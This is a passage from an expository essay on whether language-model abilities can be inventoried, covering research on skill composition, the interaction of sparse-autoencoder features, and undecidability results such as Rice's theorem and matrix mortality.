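The smaller models might have failed Skill-Mix because they didn't know the skills well enough. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two of them, which means training them further on a small set of examples. The examples were 13,957 texts that GPT-4 had written and that had received full marks for using one, two or three skills. The texts that combined two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers then tested the models on combinations of other skills, such as logic and physical common sense, which had appeared in the fine-tuning texts only one at a time.

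The success rate of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on groups of three of these held-out skills rose from 4% to 37%, and that of Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 8% to 49%. Improvement on the individual skills explains little of this. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA only on texts with a single skill, its success rate with one skill rose from 46% to 87%, but its success rate with three rose only from 4% to 5%. The same training raised Mistral's success rate with three skills from 8% to 20%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills, which carries over to skills they had never seen combined. When Claude 3 Opus, a model from another company, graded the LLaMA answers, the scores were higher but also showed an improvement.

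The models still did poorly on larger groups of skills. On groups of five held-out skills, LLaMA scored only 2% and Mistral 13%. Zhao and colleagues also note that all the skills in the study are fairly closely related.

Later studies use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, define a skill as predicting what a given function does to a string of letters. Suppose f reverses a string and g doubles every letter. A model that has learned both should be able to predict that g(f("ab")) is "bbaa". Because the researchers invented the task, they could control which functions a model learned and which compositions it was trained on.

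Yuan and colleagues first taught a model individual functions by ordinary next-token training. Reinforcement learning on compositions of two functions then enabled it to handle pairs it had not been trained on, as well as chains of more than two. The improvement carried over to a different task, provided the model already had that task's basic skills. They also report that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but did not teach it to compose them. This agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found for LLaMA. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on composed tasks also improves the individual skills, but that training on the individual skills may not be enough for the composed tasks.

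One possible reason is that composing skills involves work that single tasks never require, so a model trained on only one skill at a time has not learned to do it. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) studies models given a few examples of simple and composite tasks in the prompt, and finds that recognising a task as composite and matching each basic skill to the right step are crucial.

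Studies differ on the best way to teach models to combine skills. Yuan and colleagues found that next-token training on the same data had none of the benefits of reinforcement learning, but Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their models with next-token training and it worked well. The models Zhao and colleagues used had already been trained on a great deal of text in which people combine rhetorical and logical skills, which may be why a few thousand examples were enough.

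Results also conflict directly on whether reinforcement learning can teach composition to a model that has not seen any. *Select and Improve* (2026) uses chains of arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems brought large gains if earlier training had included some chains of two. Without those, it brought no gain, even though the model had the individual skills. The paper describes this finding as in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

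The length of the training chains may explain the conflict. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur. A model that knows two functions will sometimes apply one after the other by chance, but it may never complete a chain of five. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a family of programming puzzles that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, failed to solve even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions did not help. When training began with partial credit and then switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then jumped to nearly 100%. The same method failed on a harder family of puzzles.

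Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model do more often what it could already do occasionally. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests this with a small transformer that rewrites strings of symbols. The researchers know everything in its original training data and can check every step. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved, even with many more attempts. The dispute matters less for a list of abilities, because a model that goes from succeeding once in a thousand attempts to succeeding reliably after a short training run has gained an ability either way.

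### Simple assembly and new strategies

A model's ability to combine skills doesn't depend only on whether its training included combinations. Two studies with the same lead author trained models only on single skills and tested them on combinations, with opposite results.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, generated mathematical problems from 40 templates, each calling for one main strategy. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each skill in a pair separately, then tested it on problems that needed both. The model often improved a great deal on the single skills. On problems about rotating polygons, for example, its accuracy rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. On the combined problems, most gains were about six points or less.

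The reason becomes clearer from one of their examples. The training problems asked for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, for the real roots of a polynomial. The test problem asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1. The only real root of the first polynomial is 1, and those of the second are 2 and −2, so a model that looks for shared real roots will find none and may conclude that the polynomials have no common factor. To get the right answer, it has to apply the idea of a common factor to polynomials and look for factors without real roots, which neither training task teaches. Reinforcement learning did not improve performance on this combination.

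The researchers chose such cases on purpose, excluding problems that a model could solve by applying one skill after the other. In at least one case, the model had also not learned the component skills well. Its accuracy on pattern matching rose only from 6% to 22%, so its failure to combine that skill with another is weak evidence about whether it can combine skills. The two best combinations gained 7.5 and 15 points. When the researchers replaced one of the skills in these pairs with a neighbouring one, most of the gain disappeared.

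In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside a container. They trained it on six separate complications, including gravity, a moving container and several balls, then tested it on problems that combined two, such as gravity in a moving container. The model succeeded on 60% to 70% of the combined problems, compared with almost none before training, and on 70% to 85% of new problems with a single complication. If a program with two complications works whenever the model gets both parts right, and mistakes in the parts are independent, we would expect the model to succeed on 49% to 72% of the combined problems. Joining the parts therefore seems to have caused few or no extra failures.

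These parts fit together because a simulation can, at each time step, move the container, let gravity change the speed of the ball, and then check for a collision. The code for gravity doesn't need to change when the container moves. Sun and colleagues call this composing structurally, by merging modules, as opposed to composing strategically, by inventing new steps of reasoning. The same model almost always failed when they tested it on a different kind of motion, such as a ball whose path repeats perfectly forever.

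I find this explanation convincing, but the comparison is imperfect. The two studies use different models, and in programming a model has already seen many examples of people combining modules before this training starts. Those examples may also explain why the simulation model needed no practice with combinations, while the string model of Yuan and colleagues did.

### Depth and shape

Long chains of steps fail more often than short ones, even when the steps are easy to combine. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete eight steps without a mistake only 66% of the time. Some of the decline with depth therefore comes from accumulated errors in individual steps, and a model that makes fewer of these errors will complete longer chains even if it has learned nothing new about combining steps.

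Training models to combine skills also makes them better at it. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins problems into chains in which a model must solve each problem before it can state the next. Four models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning only on ordinary problems, solved between 40% and 70% of chains of three. With training on chains of two, they solved between 69% and 80%, and the smallest model gained 29 percentage points. As in the experiments with string functions, training on short chains improved performance on longer ones. The results don't include chains of more than three problems, so we can't tell from them how far the improvement extends.

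The number of steps isn't the only thing that makes a composition hard. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, study the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each solution has a shape, which depends on which results feed into which operations. With the numbers 1, 2, 5 and 8 and the target 24, two solutions are

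((8 − 1) + 5) × 2

2 × (5 + (8 − 1))

Both solutions use the same three operations in the same order and are three levels deep, but in the second the nested part is on the right. Park and colleagues found that models learned shallow, balanced shapes before deep, unbalanced ones, and that among shapes of equal depth, those with the nesting on the right remained fragile. This is probably because a model writes from left to right. In the first solution, it can calculate each part before it writes the next number, but in the second it has to write "2 ×" before it has worked out the rest.

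The models successfully used larger sets of numbers and new shapes, so they hadn't just memorised the shapes from training. But a statement such as "this model can combine three operations" leaves out a factor that affects whether the model will succeed.

### How many combinations count as abilities

For skills, then, the premise that parts combine holds up well. Models use skills together in ways that their training almost certainly didn't include, and a little practice with some combinations improves others. (Most of these experiments let the model write out its work, so the combining takes place over many forward passes, and it doesn't follow that the features within a single pass combine in the same way.)

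The evidence is much weaker for the premise that different combinations give different abilities. The strict version of Skill-Mix has 31 million groups of five skills, but that number is only an upper limit on the abilities they give. GPT-4 got full marks on about one in eight of the sampled groups, with three tries at each. In OMEGA, learning two skills separately often gave a model no further ability. Counting every possible chain as an ability would also include a vast number of long chains on which the model nearly always fails.

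If practice with metaphors and irony makes a model better at combining logic with physics, it makes more sense to speak of one ability to combine such skills, up to a limited number, than to count every success separately, just as we should not count every coloured shape separately. Similarly, a reviewer could describe the simulation model by listing the six complications and noting that pairs of them usually work.

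That kind of description is much shorter than an inventory, but someone has to find out where it stops being true. In OMEGA, good results on both single skills didn't show which pairs would gain 15 points and which would gain none, so the researchers had to test the pairs. Those limits can also change quickly. Zhao and colleagues raised LLaMA's success with three held-out skills from 4% to 37% using fewer than 14,000 short texts. A list of the model's skills made just beforehand would still have been accurate afterward, but an assessment of how well it combined them would have been badly out of date.

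## Whether the joint effect of features follows from their separate effects

Within a single forward pass, a model combines features, and researchers can remove these one by one or in groups and observe how the output changes. If each feature had the same effect whatever else was active, a dictionary that gave the effect of each feature would be enough to predict the effect of every combination. Researchers would not need to list the combinations, which would still be too numerous to list.

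### Additivity and interaction

Suppose features A and B each raise a model's score for some word by 1 when the other is absent. If the two together raise it by 2, their effects are additive. If together they leave it unchanged or raise it by 5, they interact. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, so it is −2 when the joint effect is 0 and 3 when the joint effect is 5.

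Three or more features can interact in ways that don't show up when they are tested singly or in pairs. A lock that needs three keys doesn't open with any one or two of them, so someone who had tried only those combinations would predict that it never opens. In general, describing how 16 features combine could take a separate number for each of their 2^16 = 65,536 subsets. If there are no interactions beyond pairs, 137 numbers are enough: a starting value, 16 single effects and 120 pair interactions.

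### How later layers break a sum

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector by adding up its entries, so at that layer their contributions add up by construction. Their effects on the output may still not add up, because later layers are not linear. For example, let s be the number of features present out of A and B, and suppose that the residual stream carries s to the output while one later neuron adds something to it:

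output = s + w × ReLU(s − 1)

With one feature present, the ReLU gives 0 and the output is 1. With both present, the ReLU gives 1 and the output is 2 + w. Setting w to −2, 0 or 3 gives joint effects of 0, 2 or 5, although the features add exactly at the earlier layer in all three networks. Attention can also cause interactions, for instance when one feature determines which earlier word a head copies from and another determines what there is to copy.

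Several features often contribute to the same neuron. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) examines a small story-writing model with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one list of features. On average, the feature that contributed most to a neuron supplied only 30% of the total contribution. Keeping only that feature at each neuron of one layer preserved 10% of the full reconstruction's performance. Adding a training penalty for features that share a neuron raised that 10% to 63%, so the amount of interaction depends partly on which list of features is used to describe the model.

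The effects of features that share a neuron can still add up, because a ReLU neuron that stays on for every combination of those features adds its inputs. Researchers have to measure outputs to find out whether the effects add up in practice.

### Removing subsets of features

The most direct measurements come from Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active dictionary entries at one layer and position and removed random subsets of them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct. They then ran the remaining layers as usual and recorded a score, such as how strongly the model favored the correct form of a verb over the wrong one. They tried 384 subsets per prompt, fitted a formula to the scores from 256 of them and tested it on the other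 128.

The simplest formula gives each feature one number and adds up the numbers for the features present. Ma and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the score this formula leaves unexplained. They tested six tasks, including copying a name and recalling a fact, in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. At layers about two thirds to three quarters of the way through these models, the formula typically left 1.5% to 8.2% of the variation unexplained, depending on the model and task. Adding a term for each pair of features usually explained most of the rest.

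The result is partly due to the entries themselves. The researchers rewrote the same 16 contributions as 16 mixtures with the same total and repeated the test, and the mixtures left more unexplained in all 18 combinations of model and task. For verb agreement in Mistral, the mixtures left 12% unexplained and the entries left 2%, though in a few other cases the two were nearly equal.

These percentages can look good even when the features' separate effects predict their joint effect poorly. In the example where A and B each add 1 and together add 5, the best additive formula for the four subsets starts from −0.75, credits each feature with 2.5, and leaves only 15% of the variation unexplained. Yet someone who had tested each feature alone would predict 2 for the pair instead of 5. Even with 5% unexplained, the joint effect in a two-feature example could be about 3 where the separate effects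 predict 2. Ma and colleagues show that an additive formula fits well once one has seen many combinations, but predicting combinations from features tested one at a time is harder.

The layer also makes a large difference. The table gives typical unexplained shares for one task, deciding whether one number is greater than another.

| Model | Layer | Single features | Singles and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
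| Gemma-3 4B | 9 | 20% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 17 | 14% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 22 | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 29 | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8 | 32% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16 | 13% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 21 | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 27 | 21% | 4.6% |

Features removed at an early layer have more layers left in which to interact, which probably explains part of the pattern. The mixtures showed a similar decline with depth. However, the figures for Llama rise again near the last layer.

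In a smaller Gemma model, the unexplained share for this task also rose with the number of features, from 4.6% with six to 8.7% with twenty. Sonnet's largest dictionary had up to 300 entries active on an average token, and nobody has shown how the trend continues for groups of that size.

### Adding features to steer a model

Researchers also steer models by adding features to their activations, and here simple sums predict the combined effect much worse. Ma and colleagues took 16 published features meant to improve Llama's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and tried 1,024 combinations. Summing the features' separate effects left 64% of the variation in overall accuracy unexplained, and adding terms for pairs of features reduced this only to 39%. In five of the exam's 14 subjects, the pair terms made predictions for new combinations worse.

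Part of this may come from counting correct answers. If two features each raise the right answer's score by half of what it needs to rank first, neither changes the count alone but together they do, even if their effects on the score add up exactly. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that most methods for combining steering directions no longer produced the desired traits once four directions were combined. More encouragingly, *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) finds that adding directions for different attributes works reliably at well-chosen layers and strengths when the directions are nearly at right angles, and less reliably as they overlap.

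Features at right angles don't necessarily have additive effects, though. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes three features with little overlap that partly stand in for one another. When the researchers suppressed one, the model substituted content from the other two, which it could not do when they suppressed all three. Testing one feature at a time would therefore understate their combined effect.

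### The same feature in another context

The formulas in the subset experiments apply to one prompt at a time, so they can fit well even if a feature interacts strongly with its context. Suppose the output is A × C, where A is a feature and C is the effect of something else in the prompt. Within any one prompt, C is fixed, so A has a constant effect and an additive formula fits perfectly. In another prompt, C may be zero, and then A has no effect.

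Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual entries from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. Few entries had one consistent effect. Entries tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly orderly effects, though these usually varied in several ways. Entries that help the model copy a word or follow a rule given in the prompt had effects scattered over the whole vocabulary.

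Copying can still be predictable despite the scatter. A feature that helps to copy a word should favour "enlarged" in one prompt and some other word in the next. This behaviour can be described in one sentence, but not by a fixed list of the words that the feature promotes. A useful dictionary would have to give a rule for such a feature and specify which parts of the context the rule depends on.

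Context also affects which entries are active. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) first trained sparse autoencoders on simulated activations built from known features. They checked whether two features together activated the same entries as the two did separately. With a large enough dictionary, the match was close, mostly between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers then tested real language models on phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel". Adding an adjective typically removed between 20% and 60% of the entries active on the noun, when it should have left them in place and added entries for its own meaning. More disappeared with each added adjective. The trend was broadly similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Some dictionaries allow only a fixed number of active entries, so they must drop one to add another, but the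 losses also occurred in dictionaries without that limit.

The contrast doesn't show whether the problem lies in the models or the dictionaries, because the simulated features were independent and no network processed them. In the middle layers of a small Gemma model, about 60% of the lost entries had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used them. Bolik and colleagues measured which entries were active, not what the model then wrote. Their result means that someone who knows the entries for "yellow" and for "shovel" can't reliably tell which entries "yellow shovel" will activate, let alone what those entries will do.

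### PolySAE and the Starbucks problem

If combinations matter, a dictionary could include them explicitly. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, do this by changing how a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations. If zᵢ is the strength of entry i, their decoder computes

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ

The first sum is the ordinary dictionary. The direction bᵢⱼ contributes only when entries i and j are both active, and cᵢⱼₖ only when i, j and k are all active. The numbers λ₂ and λ₃ set the weights of the pair and triple terms.

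PolySAE's main example is Starbucks. An ordinary dictionary can give the company its own entry, which hides any connection to "star" and "coffee", or it can use the entries for "star" and "coffee" together, which might equally describe someone drinking coffee under the stars. PolySAE can use both of those entries and add a direction for the pair.

The dictionaries in the study have 16,384 entries, which form 134 million pairs. Storing a direction for each pair would be impractical, so PolySAE uses a short rule to generate the p
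airs' terms instead. It first compresses all the strengths into a much smaller set of numbers, often 64, then squares and cubes these and converts the results back into activations. Squaring a sum produces products, as in (z₁ + z₂)² = z₁² + 2z₁z₂ + z₂², so a few squares can supply terms for every pair. For GPT-2 Small, this makes the autoencoder only about 3% larger.

To measure the benefit, the researchers used single entries to classify texts by topic, language, sentiment and so on. Scores rose by about 8 points on average, on a 100-point scale that penalises both misses and false alarms. The gain was about 12 points for GPT-2 Small but only about 3 for Gemma-2-2B, the largest model tested. The pair terms captured more than which entries often occur together. GPT-4o-mini rated 12% of a sample of 70,000 interacting pairs as highly interpretable.

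However, PolySAE did not rebuild activations more accurately than ordinary dictionaries. The pair terms therefore seem to separate parts from compounds more cleanly, without capturing much that ordinary dictionaries had missed. In a steering test, adding the entries for "Canada" and "oil" made GPT-2 Small name the Keystone XL pipeline, while adding the corresponding entries from an ordinary dictionary made it name a different pipeline. The test added only the single entries' directions, so it supports the claim that PolySAE finds better parts but does not test the pair terms. PolySAE also describes activations at only one layer, and a sum that is accurate there can still be inaccurate in later layers.

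Whether "Starbucks" is a part or a compound depends on what counts as indivisible. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) define indivisible features, or atoms. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed list, and prove that if the features occur in enough combinations, this list is the only efficient one. Any smaller list that described the activations exactly would need at least twice as many features at once for some activations. The atoms are the features on the efficient list.

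The theory predicts that larger dictionaries should keep the common atoms found in smaller ones. In two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, about 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Some of the directions without such matches were compounds. One entry for "transform" mixed mathematics, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and split into separate entries in the largest dictionary. This makes a stable list of parts more plausible than the experiments of Leask and colleagues suggested. But the theory assumes additive activations and does not cover joint effects, so Starbucks could count as one more atom.

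### How far parts and pairs go

For the later middle layers of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, the evidence favours interactions among only a few features at a time, provided that the prompt is fixed and only the most active features are considered. A formula that includes the effects of single features and pairs predicts very well what happens when those features are removed. It is less accurate at some early layers, and its predictions in the steering experiment are so poor that interactions among larger groups probably matter there. None of these studies tests joint effects in a model close to the size of today's strongest ones.

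Even where pairs are enough, they don't yet give a list for the whole model. Ma and colleagues fitted new numbers for each prompt, and Hoang and colleagues found that a feature's effect usually changes with context. Much of that context presumably reaches the layer as other features, so a description valid for every prompt would have to cover larger groups than the formula for any one prompt. As groups get larger, there are soon too many to test, so a description of the whole model would need rules for how context changes a feature's effect, like the one for copying a word. Such rules can cover groups of any size, but so far researchers have found them for only a few features.

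## Rice's theorem and the undecidability of unlimited composition

Even if we know all the parts of a system and how they fit together, we can still be unable to answer questions about the whole. Computer programs are the clearest example. A programming language has a few dozen kinds of instruction, its manual defines each one exactly, and a program's text shows how they are combined. Yet no algorithm can correctly answer a question about what a program will output for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

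### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program gives the answer only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day. Reading the code may not help either. For example, a short program can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Determining whether this program stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, the 1742 claim that no such number exists.

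No algorithm solves the halting problem. Suppose someone had written one, H, that takes the text of a program p and an input x and always answers correctly. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and does two things:

1. Use H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text.
2. If H answers yes, loop forever. If H answers no, stop.

A program can take its own text as input, just as a program that counts words can count the words in its own code. When D runs on its own text, it stops if H answers that it won't, and runs forever if H answers that it will stop. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. The argument goes back to Turing's 1936 paper *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, which used the same kind of self-reference to find limits on what machines can compute.

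### Rice's theorem and its proof

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proved a much more general result that includes the undecidability of the halting problem as one case. The function a program computes is the table of its output for each input, with a gap wherever the program runs forever. A property is behavioural if it depends only on this table, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem is that if a property is behavioural and non-trivial, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. So no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it adds correctly, whether it ever outputs 57, or whether it always gives the same outputs as a particular other program. Rice described programs by the set of numbers they output over all inputs, but essentially the same proof works for the whole table.

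The proof shows that a checker for any such property would also solve the halting problem. Take addition as the property, and suppose that a checker C reads the text of any program and correctly answers whether it adds every pair of whole numbers. We want to know whether some program p stops on an input x. We write a new program T, which takes two numbers a and b:

1. Run p on x and ignore any output.
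2. Return a + b.

If p stops on x, T reaches the second step for any a and b and adds them correctly, though perhaps very slowly. If p runs forever on x, T never outputs anything. T therefore adds correctly exactly when p stops on x, so the checker C could be used to solve the halting problem for any p and x. This would only require writing T, by pasting p and x above one line of code, and giving it to C without running it. No algorithm solves the halting problem, so C cannot exist.

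The same construction works for every other non-trivial behavioural property. Let N be a program that runs forever on every input. If N lacks the property, we pick a program Q that has it, and let T run p on x and then run Q on its own input. T computes the same function as Q if p stops on x, and the same function as N if it doesn't. If N has the property, as it does when the property is "never outputs 57", we pick a Q that lacks it and reverse the checker's answer.

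The proof uses each condition of the theorem. If the property were trivial, there might be no suitable Q. If it were not behavioural, T and Q could differ in it, because only the text of T contains p. The checker must also accept T as input whatever p is, so the theorem concerns all programs of a universal language, one in which we can write any algorithm. Finally, there must be no limit on how long p can run.

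### What falls outside the theorem

Small changes to a question can take it outside the theorem.

| Question about a program | Behavioural? | Decidable for all programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Does it add every pair of two-digit numbers correctly? | Yes | No |
| Does it do so within a million steps for each pair? | No | Yes |
| Does it stop within five steps on the input 0? | No | Yes |
| Does its text contain a loop? | No | Yes |
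| Does it ever reach line 12 of its text? | No | No |

We can decide whether a program stops within five steps on a given input by running it for five steps. We can also decide whether it does so on every input. If it reads one symbol per step, it can see at most five symbols in that time, which leaves finitely many cases to try. This property is not behavioural, because a program that returns 0 at once and one that counts to a hundred before returning 0 compute the same function.

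We can find out whether a program contains a loop by reading its text. This can also tell us about the program's behaviour, since a program with no loops or recursion always stops. Program analysers often use such connections between text and behaviour. But questions about a program's text or how it runs are not always easier to answer than questions about its outputs. For example, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it ever reaches line 12, because the lines above might contain any program.

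The first two rows of the table differ only in the time limit. With a limit of a million steps for each of the 8,100 pairs, a checker needs at most 8.1 billion steps, or about eight seconds at a billion steps a second. Without the limit, no checker can verify even this finite list of sums for every program, because a program may still be running on one of them when the checker stops.

Rice showed that excluding programs that run forever does not remove the undecidability if the number of inputs is unlimited. Suppose again that we want to know whether p stops on x. We write a program that takes a number n, runs p on x for n steps, and outputs 1 if p has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program stops on every input, but it outputs 1 for some n exactly when p stops on x. Rice extended the result to a narrower class, the primitive recursive functions, which programs can compute using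 only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. We can decide whether a program adds two-digit numbers within the million-step limit because the list of inputs is also finite.

The theorem also allows for methods that work on individual programs. If the whole text of a program is "return a + b", we can see that it adds. In Rice's words, "there will exist special methods for particular functions", but no single method can work for all of them. How far this applies to artificial intelligence is a separate question. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a given trait.

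### What a search can confirm

Rice's theorem rules out a test that always answers yes or no, but for some properties a procedure can still answer yes for every program that has the property. Suppose we want to know whether a program ever outputs 57. Trying the inputs one after another could fail, since the program may run forever on the first. Instead, we run it for one step on the input 0, then for two steps each on 0 and 1, then for three steps each on 0, 1 and 2, and so on. If the program outputs 57 on some input, we will eventually run it on that input for enough steps to see the output. If it never outputs 57, the search never ends. The University of Scranton's *Notes on Webber's Chapter 18* call such a procedure a recognition method, and reserve "decision method" for one that always halts.

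If we take turns running all programs in the same way, we get a procedure that prints the programs that output 57, even though there is no test for whether a given program outputs 57.

No algorithm can work out from a program's text how long we must search before we can safely give up, even if we are willing to wait an extremely long time. If one could, we would search for that long and answer no if nothing had turned up, and this would be a test that Rice's theorem rules out. So for any formula that computes a waiting time, some program outputs 57 only after that time has passed.

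This kind of search can confirm any property that follows from a finite number of outputs. Rice described such a property by a list of finite sets, which he called a key array. A program has the property if its outputs include every member of at least one set. He conjectured that search could not confirm any other behavioural properties, and this conjecture later became the Rice–Shapiro theorem.

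Whether a search can confirm an ability depends on how many inputs the claim covers. One successful run proves that a program can add 23 and 34. Proving that it can add all two-digit numbers takes 8,100 successful runs, which a search can still complete. No finite number of runs proves that it can add every pair of numbers. A search can't always show that a program lacks this general ability either. A wrong sum would show it, but if the program instead runs forever on some pair, no amount of waiting would prove that.

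A reviewer may want to know whether any input makes a program output a working design for a toxin. If someone can recognise such a design, one run that produces it is enough to prove that the program can output it, and a search that continues long enough will find such a run if one exists. But no search method can confirm the absence of such a design for every program that lacks one. In general, one run can refute a claim that something never happens, but a search cannot always confirm it.

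Rice's proof uses this asymmetry. If an algorithm could decide a non-trivial property of a program's set of outputs, one search could confirm the property and another could confirm its opposite. Rice showed that if a search can confirm such a property, and at least one program has it, then a program that outputs every whole number must also have it, because later outputs cannot undo the confirmation. That program would then have both the property and its opposite, which is impossible. So a search can exist for the property or for its opposite, but not for both.

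### Matrix mortality

Undecidability can arise even from a short list of simple parts, all of them fully known, so it doesn't require complex parts such as programs with millions of lines.

A 2 × 2 matrix is a grid of four numbers. The matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) moves each point (x, y) of the plane to (ax + by, cx + dy). Multiplying two matrices gives a matrix that composes their moves, so the output of one is the input of the next. The zero matrix sends every point to (0, 0). Matrix mortality is the question of whether, for a given finite list of matrices with whole-number entries, some product of them is the zero matrix. The product can use the matrices in any order and as often as we like.

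For a tiny example, take two matrices:

R has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and sends (x, y) to (x, 0).

W has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and sends (x, y) to (−y, x).

R erases the second coordinate, and using it again changes nothing. W is a quarter turn, and repeating it only turns the plane further. Neither gives zero by itself, but the product RWR does:

(x, y) → (x, 0) → (0, x) → (0, 0)

If we replace W with a matrix S that sends (x, y) to (2x, 3y), none of the infinitely many products of R and S is zero. R leaves the point (1, 0) where it is and S doubles its first coordinate, so the point never reaches (0, 0).

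No algorithm can find such an argument, or a zero product, for every list of matrices. Michael Paterson proved this in 1970 for 3 × 3 matrices. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1996) explain in *When is a pair of matrices mortal?* that his proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about dominoes. Each domino has one string of digits on top and another below, and the aim is to lay dominoes in a row, using each as often as one likes, so that the top and the bottom read the same. For example, the dominoes 1 over 12 and 21 over 1, laid in that order, give 121 on both sides. No algorithm can tell for every set of dominoes whether there is a solution, because we can design dominoes whose only solutions spell out the complete record of a program that stops.

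Matrices can do the same job because adding digits to the end of a number is simple arithmetic. Writing 21 after 1 gives 1 × 100 + 21 = 121. If t is the number on top so far and b the number below, the second domino corresponds to a 3 × 3 matrix that sends

(t, b, 1) to (100t + 21, 10b + 1, 1)

A product of such matrices therefore encodes both sides of a whole row of dominoes. Multiplying by further matrices can give the zero matrix exactly when the two numbers match. An algorithm for mortality would then also solve the domino puzzle, and therefore the halting problem.

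The list of matrices can be very short. Cassaigne, Halava and colleagues (2014) proved in *Tighter Undecidability Bounds for Matrix Mortality, Zero-in-the-Corner Problems, and More* that six 3 × 3 matrices, containing 54 whole numbers in total, are enough for undecidability. Neary (2015) also arrived at six matrices in *Undecidability in Binary Tag Systems and the Post Correspondence Problem*, using a domino puzzle with five pairs.

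Two matrices are enough if they are larger. Blondel and Tsitsiklis started with a version of Paterson's construction that uses eleven 3 × 3 matrices. They placed all eleven along the diagonal of one 33 × 33 matrix and used a second matrix to rotate their order, so that any of the eleven can come first. Some product of these two matrices is zero exactly when some product of the original eleven is zero. Cassaigne and colleagues later reduced the two matrices to 15 × 15.

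The case of 2 × 2 matrices remained open until Quartz, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) proved it undecidable too, in *Mortality Is Undecidable for 2 × 2 Integer Matrices*. Each of their lists contains 5,799 matrices, and 5,798 of these are the same in every list. We can undo each of the 5,798, and therefore any product of them, so no product of them alone is zero. The last matrix works like R in the tiny example. It flattens the plane onto one line and sends the points of another line to zero, so a zero product exists exactly when the other matrices can carry the first line onto the second.

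The direction of a line represents the state of a computation, and each of the fixed matrices carries out a small part of a step. The input affects only the last matrix, where it determines which line goes to zero. Since a product can use the matrices in any order, most products don't correspond to a valid computation. The construction excludes these by making each line correspond to a fraction. A wrong step puts a particular prime into the denominator, and no later matrix can remove it.

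This is a recent preprint, and its authors developed the proof with the help of AI systems. However, Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, has verified the whole argument, and Paterson's result for 3 × 3 matrices does not depend on the new proof. If the new proof holds, no algorithm can tell which lines the 5,798 fixed matrices can reach from a given starting line, even if we know everything about each matrix.

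### The effect of a length limit

These results all allow products of any length. Blondel and Tsitsiklis also studied products whose length is given in advance. Two matrices have only 2^k products of exactly k factors, so an algorithm can try them all. This takes about a million attempts for k = 20. For k = 60 it takes about 1.2 × 10^18 attempts, or more than 36,000 years at a million attempts a second.

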